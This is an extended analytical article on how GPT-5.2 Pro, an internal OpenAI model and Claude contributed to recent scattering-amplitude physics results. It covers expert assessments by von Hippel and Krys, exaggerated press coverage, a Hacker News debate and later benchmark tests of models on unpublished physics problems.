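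| Did the model succeed in one shot, without retries or feedback? | Unknown | It had feedback; the transcript cannot rule out other attempts |
| What did the run cost? | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| How easy would it have been for the authors, or for other experts? | Strominger himself is unsure | The transcript cannot answer this |

The first answer does not cover the section on symmetry. Lupsasca told Latent Space that Strominger really wanted to understand this part, and that the authors led the model to it in a separate chat, which they did not share.

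Lupsasca says in the same interview that the group needed only the publicly available GPT-5.2 Pro for the graviton work. If so, cost matters less here, because any physicist with access to that model could try something similar. But the graviton paper also credits the internal model, so one of the two accounts must be incomplete.

OpenAI says only that the extension to gravity would have taken human authors considerable time. That is plausible, but nobody tested it. Von Hippel's distinction between the authors and other experts also matters, because a colleague more familiar with computer algebra might have found the short gluon formula sooner.

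Because so much is missing, von Hippel does not draw large conclusions about where the technology is heading. He does not know whether the gluon result adds anything to what people already knew about that.

### What happens to the students

Von Hippel doubts that professors would use this capability instead of taking on students, even if OpenAI sold it cheaply enough. Professors in theoretical fields sometimes take on students for the result, but more often they do it to educate someone, build up a research group or do their share of the department's work. A model helps with none of this. He thinks working with an AI company is attractive now partly because it brings publicity, and that this attraction will disappear once such results are routine.

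Von Hippel seems somewhat too reassuring. The physicists tried ChatGPT without success in spring 2025, before OpenAI was involved, because they were stuck and wanted the answer. Professors who care about a result may well try a model first, and some projects that would once have waited for a student will then no longer be available.

Von Hippel is more worried about the students. If the capability became even cheaper, they could use it on the projects their professors give them. These projects are meant to make students capable of more impressive work and give them some affection for the field. A student who hands the project to a model may still get a correct formula, but will have missed the purpose of the exercise.

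Lupsasca, who has supervised graduate students, describes the same problem from the professor's side. He told Latent Space that professors keep a few easy problems in reserve for new students. The professor already knows that the problem has an answer and roughly how to reach it, and the student learns the surrounding material while solving it. Lupsasca thinks that current models can probably solve many of these problems easily. He also says that young physicists prove to themselves that they can do long, arduous calculations by doing them, and that the field has no good answer yet to this problem.

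Von Hippel is nevertheless optimistic. The hardest part of his training came in his second year, when he had finished his courses but was still far from being able to do research. He thinks the gap between coursework and research is growing, and that a patient teacher who can explain anything at any level of detail would help students cross it. In his own work, he spends much less time confused, and he can use ten chats to try different approaches and see which look promising.

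An experienced physicist gets more out of these benefits than a beginner does. Lupsasca already has the confidence that he says comes from difficult calculations, and he can tell when one of the ten routes is nonsense. A student who uses a model to get through every confusing stretch may never develop either. Neither Lupsasca nor von Hippel offers evidence about how students use these tools, so it is unclear whether explanation on demand makes up for the lost practice.

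In *Hypothesis* (4gravitons, 2026), an earlier post about the gluon paper, von Hippel argues that scientists rarely write down how they arrive at their ideas. Papers present a polished argument and leave out the wrong turns, so students depend on mentors to show them how research is done. He suspects that this gap in the written record also explains why language models may be bad at coming up with the right idea at the right time. If he is right, a student who replaces a mentored project with a series of prompts loses more than practice, because the model lacks what the mentor would have taught.

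## Jakub Krys's assessment as a former amplitudes researcher

Krys was much more impressed than von Hippel, whose post came out in the same month as Krys's essay. He finished a doctorate on scattering amplitudes at Durham University in 2024 and mentions no tie to an AI company. He already knew more than half of the works the gluon paper cites, and he writes that he had never before been able to judge an AI result at the frontier of research so confidently. That confidence applies mainly to the gluon paper, because he estimates that he understands about 90 per cent of it but perhaps 30 per cent of the graviton paper.

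His own research also differed from both. In his thesis, *Techniques for high-multiplicity scattering amplitudes and applications to precision collider physics* (Krys, 2024), he calculated two-loop amplitudes for three processes, including the production of a Higgs boson with a pair of bottom quarks. The main obstacle in such work is the size of the algebra. He got around it partly by using finite fields, calculating with whole numbers modulo a prime so that intermediate results cannot keep growing. The gluon proof involves only tree diagrams, and its difficulty lies in the iε terms and signs that matter where the ordinary formulas break down. Krys therefore knew the textbook results well, but his thesis relied on different methods.

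### Who did what in the gluon paper

Krys covers the physics briefly and refers readers to David Louapre's article on the gluon paper for more, describing it as more detailed on the physics and briefer on the AI. He is mainly interested in who did what, and he divides the paper into three parts.

Krys credits the humans alone with the first part, finding the gap in the proof that the amplitudes vanish. He bases this on the paper and on Lupsasca's posts. The mathematics takes only a few steps, but somebody first had to look for holes in a textbook argument. He thinks deciding what to question is harder than combining known facts, and that people are still better at it, though he doubts this will last.

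Krys regards the second part, shortening the expressions and guessing the general formula, as joint work. He disagrees with the critics he expects to call the model only a sophisticated calculator, because someone using an algebra program has to know which manipulations to apply, in what order, and how to group the terms. A bad choice leads back to the starting point or to a true but useless statement such as 0 = 0. He considers this a PhD-level skill, though not a superhuman one, and says doctoral students spend much of their time on such work.

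Krys labels the proof "AI-only (?)", with the question mark because nobody had released the prompts. He puts his own chance of finding it without strong assistance at under 5 per cent. He doubts that most of his fellow students would do better, and suspects it would take an experienced team. He is impressed by how many separate pieces of knowledge, from obscure areas of particle theory, had to be combined. He would be less impressed if the researchers had walked the model through each step, but he thinks that unlikely.

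Krys admits that he does not fully follow one step of the proof, the argument that the retarded terms vanish. The gluon paper bases it on a "weighted-variance identity" without writing the identity out. GPT-5.2 Pro did write out a version for trees in the graviton transcript that OpenAI released, and a row of gluons is a special case of a tree. Cutting the line between particles u and v leaves two groups, A and B. With Ω for a group's total ω, and z̃ with a group's label for its weighted average, the identity is

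Σ Ω_A Ω_B (z̃_A − z̃_B)(z̃ᵤ − z̃ᵥ) = Σ ωᵢωⱼ(z̃ᵢ − z̃ⱼ)²

The left side adds up all the lines and the right side all the pairs of particles. For three outgoing particles in a row, with ω = 1 and z̃ = 0, 1 and 5, the first line contributes 1·2·(0 − 3)(0 − 1) = 6 and the second 2·1·(½ − 5)(1 − 5) = 36, for a total of 42. The pairs also give 1 + 25 + 16 = 42. The right side is a sum of squares with positive weights, so at least one line must make a positive contribution. A retarded term survives only if every contribution is negative, so all of these terms vanish.

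Checking this identity takes little more than school algebra, so Krys probably had trouble with the step because the published sketch is so compressed. Finding such an identity is harder than checking it, and his 5 per cent figure refers to finding the whole proof, which also requires the identity from time-ordered perturbation theory and a way to solve the recursion.

### "Move 37"

Krys writes that he tried hard not to be impressed and failed, and he calls the episode his personal "Move 37" moment. The phrase refers to the 37th move that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in the second game of its March 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to expert commentators but turned out to be strong, and AlphaGo won. People now use the phrase for the moment when an AI system does something in their field that they had thought it could not do. Krys also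 quotes Bartosz Naskręcki, who contributed problems to the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had a similar experience when GPT-5.4 solved one of his.

The comparison with AlphaGo slightly overstates what the models did. AlphaGo chose its move from all the possible ones, whereas physicists had chosen the gluon problem and worked out the first cases. Krys accepts this limit and does not think anyone can yet tell a model to do theoretical physics and come back a day later to a breakthrough, but he considers that an unreasonable standard. He had expected results like these to take more than three years to arrive.

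His verdict covers both papers, including the graviton paper, which he discovered only as he was finishing the essay.

### Why he thinks gravity is harder

Krys writes that adapting a proof from gluons to gravitons is a natural next step, but takes much more than changing a few letters. The outline may stay the same while each step needs different theorems, tricks and consistency checks, with pitfalls that only specialists in quantum gravity would anticipate.

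The two recursions illustrate part of this. An ordered list of nine plus-helicity gluons can be cut in two at only eight places, but nine gravitons, which have no order, can be split into two groups in 255 ways.

Krys estimates that leading researchers would have needed at least weeks of concentrated effort, possibly several months. His estimate is untested, like OpenAI's vaguer claim, and concerns the paper he understands least. Weeks seem more plausible than months for this group, which already had the gravity recursion and experience with tree sums. Even so, GPT-5.2 Pro took under four hours of thinking time to get from that recursion to the product formula.

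Krys was surprised by how little the user needed to tell the model. He had expected physicists to correct its mistakes and point it to the right theorems, but found mostly short nudges such as "go ahead". In the transcript that OpenAI released, the user did tell the model to apply the matrix-tree theorem, but the model had already brought it up in its first answer about gravity.

Elsewhere Krys plays down the human contribution. He describes the gravity recursion and the new consistency checks as two caveats, although the recursion is the equation the model had to solve. His list of the remaining prompts omits the user's request for an explicit check of a central formula. A non-expert might have accepted the formula without asking for a check.

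He also writes that Guevara and colleagues themselves admit that AI generated the core ideas of the graviton paper, but in the paper they claim less than that for the models. Krys also assumes that the internal model was responsible for much of the appendices on the recursion and on symmetry. He may be right about symmetry, but GPT-5.2 Pro had already produced most of the recursion argument in the transcript.

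### Dating the transcript

Krys dated the exchange from its web address, which is better evidence than the stamp on its pages. The address of a ChatGPT conversation contains the time it was created, as a hexadecimal count of seconds since the start of 1970. For the published chat this gives 06:26 GMT on 17 February 2026, 15 days before the graviton paper came out. He calls that "insanely quick" for a field in which many researchers publish no more than three papers a year, and concludes that AI must have done most of the work.

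The 15 days are a minimum, however, because the published chat continues an earlier one. The transcript OpenAI released includes the earlier chat's address, and the same method dates that chat to 01:36 GMT on the same day. It was probably also a copy, so the first prompt is likely older than 17 February, as the gluon announcement's remark about gravitons had already suggested.

### Could a model have found the loophole?

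Krys tested whether a model could have found the loophole itself, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in extended thinking mode. He switched off web search so that it could not look up the gluon paper. He wrote three prompts, each summarizing the usual counting argument for why single-minus gluon amplitudes vanish, and ran each three or four times.

| What the prompt revealed | What the model did |
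|---|---|
| Nothing; it asked whether the argument always holds or has exceptions | Pointed out that loop diagrams give nonzero amplitudes, and recalled more elegant proofs |
| Someone had recently found a flaw | Thought for much longer and examined many technical subtleties, but missed the flaw |
| The argument fails for certain momenta; the model should name them and the signature of the spacetime | Found the half-collinear regime in Klein signature every time |

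The model gave almost identical answers each time it ran a given prompt. Krys read the summaries of its reasoning as well as its conclusions. He thinks it did better on the second prompt than he would have in a day or more, even though it failed. On the third, he thinks he would have had less than a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, even during his doctorate. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also found the flaw when he gave it a hint.

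The hint was strong. Apart from the order of time and space, a four-dimensional spacetime can have only three signatures, with zero, one or two time directions. With no time direction, a particle with real, nonzero momentum cannot be massless. The prompt gave ordinary spacetime as an example of the format, so for a reader who suspected a different answer, the only candidate left was Klein signature, which has two time directions. In that signature, the familiar three-particle exception already has the alignment in question. Krys says he was not familiar with Klein signature, which helps explain why the hint seemed weaker to him than it would to someone who was.

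The experiment shows that Opus 4.6 could reconstruct the loophole when given a rough idea of where to look. This is less than the physicists achieved, because a gap in the proof does not establish that the amplitude is nonzero. The successes are unlikely to be luck because Krys repeated the runs, but all the runs used the same wording. Krys could not publish the chats, so nobody else can check his reading of them.

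Two additional prompts would have made the test more informative. One could have mentioned special momenta without asking about the signature, to show which part of the hint mattered. The other could have given the same hint about a sound argument, to see whether the model would invent a flaw.

The model's failures on the first two prompts are at least as interesting as its success on the third. It failed even when told that a flaw existed, which the physicists did not know when they questioned the rule. This supports Krys's view that the humans contributed substantially by deciding to question it.

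Krys also argues that if the model's answer to the third prompt was mere recall, then only the brightest doctoral students are creative, because he and most of his peers would probably have done no better. But people can fail for lack of knowledge rather than creativity, and someone who has never encountered Klein signature faces a different problem from a model trained on text about it.

### Why Krys and von Hippel disagree

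Krys and von Hippel agree that people chose the question, and neither thinks that a standard simplify command would have shortened the gluon expressions. They disagree about how difficult the gluon proof is. Von Hippel writes on 4gravitons that most of it is not terribly difficult, while Krys thinks the proof would probably take a team with more experience than a new PhD.

Much of the difference between Krys's and von Hippel's assessments comes from whom they have in mind. Von Hippel imagines an unusually bright student with several months, an advisor and nearby colleagues, while Krys asks what he could do without strong help. Their answers are partly compatible, since an exceptional student might well find a proof that a typical graduate has less than a 5% chance of finding.

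Krys and von Hippel disagree over whether the work would take a team, and von Hippel's view has more support. The individual steps are short, and the identity from time-ordered perturbation theory generalizes a two-term version that the gluon authors call well known. Short steps can still be hard to find, so the proof wasn't necessarily easy. It may also have looked harder to Krys because his thesis was about large loop calculations.

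Krys and von Hippel both admire breadth of knowledge in a person, but only Krys gives the model similar credit for it. He sees bringing so many scattered pieces together as the achievement. Krys's view is the better guide for physicists deciding whether a model could help with a stuck calculation, because how the model came to know the right technique makes no difference to them. Von Hippel's reservation matters more for predicting what a model will do when the technique isn't in the literature.

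In its February roundup, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic emphasized a third part of the gluon work, the short formula. The roundup says the model found this formula and the authors had not, and it credits the humans with the problem, the framework and the checking. Finding the formula includes choosing the region as well as making the guess that von Hippel considers easy.

The missing prompts help explain why von Hippel and Krys differ about the future, though not why they disagree about the proof's difficulty, since both could read the same proof. Von Hippel declines to draw conclusions about the future without the prompts, whereas Krys infers from OpenAI's phrase about twelve hours of reasoning and the short prompts in the graviton transcript that the internal model worked largely by itself. Lupsasca's later account partly supports this inference, since the group gave the internal model the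 region but not the formula. Krys expects theoretical physics to follow software engineering, where he thinks coding agents crossed a threshold in 2025.

A more direct way to judge how hard the problem is would be to give several doctoral students the same recursion and region and see how far they get. Nobody has reported doing this. A reader who commented on Krys's essay suggested a checklist of what authors should disclose if they want a paper to count as evidence of a model's ability. The prompts would be an obvious item on the checklist, though the reader wondered how much it would achieve.

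## Press coverage and public discussion

The graviton paper received little press coverage. Searches by name for articles in Nature, Science, Quanta, New Scientist, Physics World, Scientific American and large newspapers found none about it. The searches could have missed a brief item, but the paper clearly did not get the wave of coverage that followed the gluon paper. Most of the sites that covered the graviton paper were small technology or cryptocurrency outlets reworking OpenAI's announcement. Users of the programmers' forum Hacker News argued about it for a day.

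### Why the gluon paper got more attention

Search listings show that Science covered the gluon paper. The large Indian broadcaster NDTV also covered it, under the headline *ChatGPT Spends 12 Hours Reasoning To Derive New Physics Formula*. The headline treats two models as one. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed the formula, and an unreleased internal OpenAI model later did the twelve hours of reasoning. The article also quotes two passages from OpenAI's announcement as if they came from the preprint. The only outside physicist it quotes is Nathaniel Craig, whose comments OpenAI had already published.

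The Harvard Gazette, the news outlet of Strominger's university, did its own interviews, but only with Strominger and Lupsasca. It described the physics carefully, writing that physicists "sometimes presumed" such amplitudes could not exist, which is if anything milder than the paper's wording. It was less careful about the AI, reporting that the internal model solved the problem "in its entirety", which is fair only if the problem means finding and proving the short formula.

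OpenAI made the February story easy to report. The title of its announcement credited GPT-5.2 with deriving a new result, and the text included praise from two outside physicists. The text also mentioned that the extension to gravitons already existed, which left less to report in March. In March, OpenAI chose the title *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons*, which does not mention AI, and quoted nobody. These differences probably explain much of the drop in coverage, though no editor has said so.

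The data science podcast SuperDataScience covered both preprints and said they were generating "enormous buzz" among physicists as well as AI researchers. There is little public sign of such interest in the graviton paper. A few specialists discussed the gluon paper in detail, and some of them later used the graviton result. The podcast also said the physicists had been stuck on a problem for months, which is true only of the gluon work.

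### Overturned textbooks

The language became stronger between the paper and the press coverage. Guevara and colleagues write in the graviton paper's abstract that single-minus amplitudes are "often presumed to vanish". In the introduction they write, more mildly, that it is "sometimes stated" that self-dual gravity has no nonzero tree amplitudes beyond three gravitons. OpenAI described the amplitudes in its announcement as interactions "long assumed to vanish". On the same day, Hiller (2026) wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.2 Pro Helps Physicists Crack Quantum Gravity Problem*, on the cryptocurrency site Blockchain.News, that the two papers "overturn decades of textbook assumptions".

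The paper does not support the word "overturn", because the textbook answer still holds for momenta without the special alignment. TechDefused's *OpenAI extends single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* more accurately says that the researchers found an exception to a result that holds under standard conditions.

A more serious problem is that OpenAI's two announcements do not mention that real particles in our spacetime cannot meet the conditions for these interactions. In both, Lupsasca writes that the interactions "can in fact arise" under certain conditions, which could easily lead a reader to imagine a rare kind of collision that physicists had overlooked. The restriction appears in the first lines of the abstract, but OpenAI was writing for people who would not read the abstract. NDTV reported that interactions once deemed impossible can occur, and neither Hiller nor TechDefused mentions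 the restriction.

### "Crack Quantum Gravity Problem"

The problem in Hiller's headline is much larger than the one in the paper. Guevara and colleagues call reconciling gravity with quantum mechanics a central challenge, then turn to self-dual gravity, which they describe as a more manageable "toy model" for addressing it. They write that a complete quantum solution of the toy model is "conceivably within reach" and might help explain the full theory. Their paper calculates only tree amplitudes, so it doesn't provide that solution.

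OpenAI was fairly modest, calling the result "a small step" towards reconciling the two theories. Hiller mentioned the goal of reconciling them but left out that the step was small. TechDefused made a similar change to OpenAI's subtitle, which said researchers used GPT-5.2 Pro to help find a new mathematical result. TechDefused wrote that they used it to help crack a long-standing puzzle. The paper does address a puzzle about self-dual gravity, but TechDefused doesn't mention it. Its article is otherwise restrained.

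Hiller also writes that the preprint shows "for the first time" how Penrose's symmetry acts on gravitons, whereas OpenAI had written that it shows this "in the simplest possible context". The difference matters because Guevara, Himwich and Miller had already applied the symmetry to other graviton amplitudes in 2025.

The boldest claim about quantum gravity comes from AI Productivity's *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.2 Pro to Extend Gluon Physics Result to Gravitons*, which reports that Lupsasca has publicly said he hopes to reach a mathematically sound theory of quantum gravity in this way by the end of 2026. The article does not say where he said this, and neither paper states such a goal. The article says the track record so far "backs up the ambition", but two papers on tree amplitudes are weak support for a forecast about the full quantum theory.

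### A discovery by the model alone

The claim that AI made the discovery by itself is more common in coverage of the gluon paper than of the graviton paper. The website Dear Hueman describes the textbook rule and says GPT-5.2 showed it to be wrong. The Quantum Insider gave its 2026 article a similar headline, *AI Scientist Spots What Physicists Missed in Gluon Scattering*, but the text describes the system as a lab assistant and correctly credits GPT-5.2 Pro with conjecturing the key formula. AI Productivity credits the same model with finding a pattern that physicists "had overlooked for decades".

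In the gluon paper, Guevara and colleagues credit the models with the short formula and its proof, not with finding that the amplitudes are nonzero. The pattern appears only in expressions that the group had recently worked out, so nobody had overlooked it for decades. AI Productivity has better support for its conclusion that the model found something the researchers had missed and that they then verified it.

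The division of work between people and AI is harder to summarize for the graviton paper, and journalists both overstated and understated the model's role. Hiller describes AI as handling "the creative mathematical leaps" while people check and write up the results. This goes further than OpenAI, which had contrasted checking and writing only with "generating initial conjectures". The transcript also shows that a user supplied the starting equation and suggested an ordering before the model found the decisive condition. TechDefused understates the model's role by reporting that it assisted with parts of the derivation, when GPT-5.2 Pro produced most of the proof that uses the recursion.

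Some articles also misstated the papers' publication status or dates. ScatterAI's *GPT-5.2 Derives a Verified Novel Formula in Theoretical Physics* (2026) introduces the gluon paper as a preprint, then a few sentences later calls it "a peer-reviewed physics discovery". OpenAI had said only that the paper was being submitted for publication. Bishop's *OpenAI GPT-5.2 Derives New Theoretical Physics Result in Landmark AI Discovery* (2026), published on 3 March, gives that day as the preprint's publication date, which is almost three weeks too late. Blockchain.News ran Bishop's article one day before Hiller's, so it reported two apparent breakthroughs in two days.

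### Articles written from a title

Several pages about the graviton paper show little sign that anyone had read it. AIToolly's *Discussion on Extending Single-Minus Amplitudes to Gravitons* (2026) is a news item about a Hacker News post. It states that the post's text was the single word "Comments", and the rest of the item is guesswork based on the title.

Mewayz, a business software company, published a long article under the same title, also with the word "Comments" at the top. The article probably came from the same feed. It never mentions AI, presumably because OpenAI's title doesn't, and it compares the unification of physics to the company's product. An AI news site's rewrite of OpenAI's post and DevArgus' *Quantum Gravity Research Accelerated by GPT-5.2 Pro* (2026) discuss the model, but both get basic facts wrong.

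| Where | Statement | What the paper supports |
|---|---|---|
| AI news site | The model was "GPT-4.2 Pro" | It was GPT-5.2 Pro, with an internal model |
| AI news site | Nonzero amplitudes are crucial to the consistency of quantum gravity | No such claim; they remain zero for ordinary momenta |
| Mewayz | Researchers derived the graviton amplitude by combining two gluon amplitudes | The derivations use a recursion and a symmetry |
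| DevArgus | "Single-minus" is a technique that sets all helicities but one to minus | It is a type of amplitude, with one minus and the rest plus |

The Mewayz error is the hardest for an outsider to spot, because the double copy does work for many other gravity amplitudes.

### The argument on Hacker News

A user posted OpenAI's announcement to Hacker News late on 4 March. It drew fewer than twenty comments, mostly about language models in general. A commenter called behnamoh, who claims to be an LLM researcher but names no employer, framed the debate by arguing that models fail on anything outside their training data and succeed only if the person writing the prompt already knows the answer. Behnamoh wrote that it was "highly likely" that somebody had solved the graviton problem before and that the model had picked up the solution.

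Another user, MajimasEyepatch, pointed out that the researchers had given the model their gluon paper and asked for the analogous result in gravity, which presumably did not exist yet. MajimasEyepatch also called the result incremental. JProthero invited behnamoh to find the earlier solution, since Strominger and his colleagues would then have to cite it.

The public record strongly suggests that GPT-5.2 Pro did not copy the result. No one in the thread named an earlier derivation, and neither have the specialists who have since examined or used the result. The model helped to produce the gluon paper, so it is very unlikely to have seen that paper in training; it had the text because the user pasted it in. The transcript also shows that the model started with a wrong formula, which is hard to explain if it was recalling the answer.

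Behnamoh's suspicion was still reasonable in general, because models can help physicists by retrieving forgotten results, and an outsider can't always tell a retrieved result from a new one. Lupsasca told the Harvard Gazette that he began to change his mind about AI when an earlier version of ChatGPT solved an equation about the magnetic fields around pulsars in 11 minutes. It used an identity from an obscure Norwegian mathematics journal of the 1950s, and its answer contained a typo.

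MajimasEyepatch's word "incremental" fits much of the graviton work, since Guevara and colleagues had already announced the extension in the gluon paper and most of the tools were familiar. The commenter muhdeeb argued more generally that language models are marvellous at interpolation and worthless at extrapolation. The graviton proof does not fit neatly into either category, because its outline follows the gluon proof but the outlier condition that makes the short formula possible has no counterpart there.

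One commenter, gus_massa, thought the move from gluons to gravitons might be very hard, because combining two spins of 2 gives more possibilities than combining two spins of 1. The paper's derivation doesn't use the rules for combining spins, and the squared bracket in its recursion already accounts for the graviton's spin.

In reply, wat10000 said that the prompter doesn't need to know the answer, because recognizing a correct one is enough and is often much easier than producing it. That is closer to what happened, since the user did not supply the product formula. But recognizing a correct answer also takes expertise, and here it took some persistence, because the model's first formula was wrong yet passed both of the checks in the user's prompt.

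Behnamoh also accused OpenAI of showing off a "one-in-a-million" success. Nothing supports that figure, though a single published conversation cannot establish a success rate either.

The demand for OpenAI to disclose its training data arose when behnamoh objected that nobody could otherwise search for an earlier solution. Neither of OpenAI's announcements describes that data. JProthero answered that people could still search the published literature, which is right for this result because the field's literature is small and well indexed. A list of training documents would mainly help people search unpublished or obscure material. The missing gluon prompts would be more useful for judging the model's contribution to the two papers.

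Another commenter, JProthero, did not claim to understand the result but trusted that Strominger would not have signed a paper he thought wrong or uninteresting. A self-described former theoretical physicist, micheles, called the result remarkable and agreed with OpenAI that work in the field will shift from calculating by hand to verifying results. Neither comment is much evidence about the paper. Readers no longer need to rely on reputation, because the formula has since matched an independent calculation in matrix theory.

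### Anthropic's comment on the gluon paper

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, published one of the most careful short accounts of the gluon work in *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026). The page is dated 1 February but discusses the 13 February announcement. Anthropic calls the physics of the nonzero amplitude "the main result" and treats the short formula as a bonus that makes further work easier. It credits people with the insight about where to look, and traces part of that insight to earlier work by Witten and by Roiban, Spradlin and Volovich. GPT-5.2 recognized patterns in symbolic expressions, which Anthropic considers useful but different from a conceptual leap.

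Anthropic has a commercial reason to play down a rival's success, but it divides the credit the same way the gluon paper does. It even ranks the result above a project in which the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz closely supervised Anthropic's own model, Claude, because GPT-5.2 contributed something the human authors had not found.

The judgment only partly applies to the graviton paper. By then the physicists expected the amplitude to be nonzero, so that was less surprising, and the comparison with matrix theory relied on the short product formula. Anthropic's question about how far the method extends beyond highly structured algebra is still relevant, because the graviton calculation was also highly structured.

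In the same roundup, Anthropic describes First Proof, a more direct response to worries about training data. It is a set of ten research-level mathematics problems that its organizers had solved but not published. OpenAI claimed six correct answers, but Anthropic noted that at least one prompt had suggested a specific method of proof, and argued that carrying out a "well-hinted proof strategy" is a very different achievement from solving a problem. The graviton transcript also contains hints, such as the user's suggestion to try a particular ordering, but they are less specific.

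## Later tests of AI models in theoretical physics

The graviton transcript records one success, in which a user who knew the subject steered the model. In March nobody knew how often a model would manage something similar with less help. Better evidence came between August and November 2026 from a long calculation by Anthropic's Claude, a benchmark of 50 unpublished problems, and a proposed quantum theory of gravity developed with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

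### Von Hippel's challenge

In August, von Hippel published *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* on his blog. He dismissed AI's existing results on amplitudes as "student-level" and named some problems that it would impress him to see AI solve. These included finding out whether N = 8 supergravity gives infinite answers at seven loops and calculating the six-particle amplitude at nine loops in N = 4 super Yang–Mills theory, the highly symmetric relative of the theory of gluons.

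Von Hippel chose these problems because physicists could in principle solve them with known methods, but the calculations seemed to need too much computing power. He was less interested in whether AI has new ideas than in whether it can get around a computational limit, because many frightening scenarios about AI require calculations that look impossibly large. He therefore required the AI to use only the computing resources an academic can get.

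The nine-loop problem concerns six gluons, two of them with minus helicity. At tree level the answer is the Parke–Taylor formula, and each loop adds a much longer correction. Dixon and Li (2026) report in *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* that physicists had reached eight loops using a duality that relates the amplitude to a simpler three-particle quantity. Lance Dixon, of SLAC and Stanford, leads much of this work. Von Hippel had coauthored papers on the five-, six- and seven-loop steps.

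At this level, physicists use a "bootstrap" instead of adding up Feynman diagrams. They start from a general form for the answer and use physical conditions to fix the unknown coefficients. In a simple example, a function of the form a + bx + cx² must stay the same when x changes sign, equal 3 at x = 0 and vanish at x = 1. The only function that meets these conditions is 3 − 3x².

The unknowns in the six-gluon amplitude are the coefficients of "words" written in a nine-letter alphabet, where each letter stands for a combination of the momenta. A word has two letters per loop, so there are 9¹⁸ (about 1.5 × 10¹⁷) conceivable words at nine loops, 81 times as many as at eight. The physical conditions exclude almost all of them, but von Hippel had good reason to expect the remaining calculation to be very large.

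### What Claude calculated

Two physicists at Anthropic told von Hippel at the end of August that they had the answer. Zhang (2026) reports in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, that the team ran a public model, Claude Fable 5.1, in Claude Science, Anthropic's product for researchers. They described the problem in one sentence and then asked only for a progress report every few hours. The model worked for several days and carried out the bootstrap by two independent routes, which agreed on all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients. One part of the answer has 30 billion terms when written out in full, according to Xinzhiyuan's *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026).

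Dixon then verified the result independently. He told Anthropic that most theorists he knew had accepted that language models would change physics one day, and that for him that day was 1 September. Other specialists have begun to cite the calculation. *Antipodal Self-Duality for Generalized Fishnets from Integrability* (2026) lists Claude as the author of one reference and separately cites a data record of the six-gluon amplitudes through nine loops.

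The answer is therefore well supported, but the account of how little guidance the model needed comes from Anthropic. Von Hippel writes on 4gravitons that he has not seen the model's logs. He saw little reason for suspicion, because the team could look up details when he asked and other scientists can try similar problems with the same product. That access is an advantage over the gluon work, where the proof came from a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use.

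Anthropic also paid von Hippel for a guest post about the result, published on its site on 25 September (von Hippel (2026), in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*). He says he accepted only light edits and signed nothing, not even a confidentiality agreement. His fee was about the middle of what journalism would have paid for the same time. The payment is a reason to read the post with some care. His own blog has more sceptical remarks, which make the result look less dramatic.

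### Why he calls it a recipe

On 4gravitons, von Hippel writes that the nine-loop problem had a "clear recipe", though not an easy one to follow, which specialists had refined and explained over several papers. He had wrongly expected it to need so much computing power that somebody would have to invent a new technique. Another group obtained most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI.

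The cost shows how far off the expectation was. Von Hippel puts it at about $1,000. Zhang gives $1,000 to $2,000 for each route and a few thousand dollars in total, so von Hippel's figure probably leaves out the second calculation, which confirmed the first. At least 90 per cent of the computing cost was for running the language model rather than for the calculation itself, which means that the real obstacle had been the labour of writing and debugging the code.

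Claude solved the problem von Hippel named but did not pass the test he had in mind. He wanted to see an AI get past a computational barrier, and the computation for this problem was much easier than he had thought. He instead draws a practical conclusion about what a theoretical physicist with $1,000 to spare can now do. By comparison, he says, OpenAI paid $15 million to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

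Anthropic's approach also bothered von Hippel. He had expected the company to contact an academic before starting, as OpenAI had done with the gluon problem, but its physicists contacted Dixon only after they had a solution. Von Hippel has asked them to talk to the scientists involved before they attempt anything else on his list.

Of the views people expressed in March, this case most weakens behnamoh's claim, made in the Hacker News argument about the graviton paper, that a model succeeds only if the person writing the prompt already knows the answer, because nobody knew the nine-loop answer. The case also supports Krys's inference that models can work through a long calculation largely by themselves. It is more consistent with von Hippel's comparison of the gluon work to a student project, since extending an established method by one step is a classic student task, although few students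 would finish this one in days.

### Fifty unpublished problems

One success on a chosen problem is weak evidence of reliability. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, had begun to look into reliability in the spring, when he gave a model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong, though it did better than he expected. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes how this grew into a benchmark. Raju wrote on his blog that he was asking colleagues to give up a possible publication or do a small research project just for the test.

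*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, which Raju coordinated with Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind, whose Gemini was one of the models tested. Its 50 problems, five of them on scattering amplitudes, come from eleven areas. Each problem had to come from current research and have an answer that is easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. A world expert would typically need a day or less to solve one, and someone from a neighbouring speciality much longer. Chandra and colleagues kept problems that models could solve, so the set is closer to a sample of ordinary research calculations than to a collection of trick questions.

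Most contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough to require a new answer. One problem is to calculate the Page time, roughly when information starts to come out of an evaporating black hole, in a particular four-dimensional model. Raju and others had published the five-dimensional version. A solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations, and write a program that handles the points where they become singular. This took Raju about a day, even though he could start from his earlier work.

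GPT-5.2 Pro's work on gravitons was much like these tests, but on a larger scale and with the new recursion supplied. The models also made similar mistakes. On the Page time problem, two of the weaker models used five-dimensional formulas without changing them, and GPT-5.2 Pro had incorrectly carried a factor over from gluons to gravitons.

The organizers turned algebraic answers into numbers so they could grade them automatically. For example, one question originally asked for the rate at which axions (hypothetical particles) turn into light inside a material. The organizers specified the material's properties and asked for the rate in two cases. Each model ran once on every problem and could write and run code. The test had two versions, one with web search and one without.

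| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

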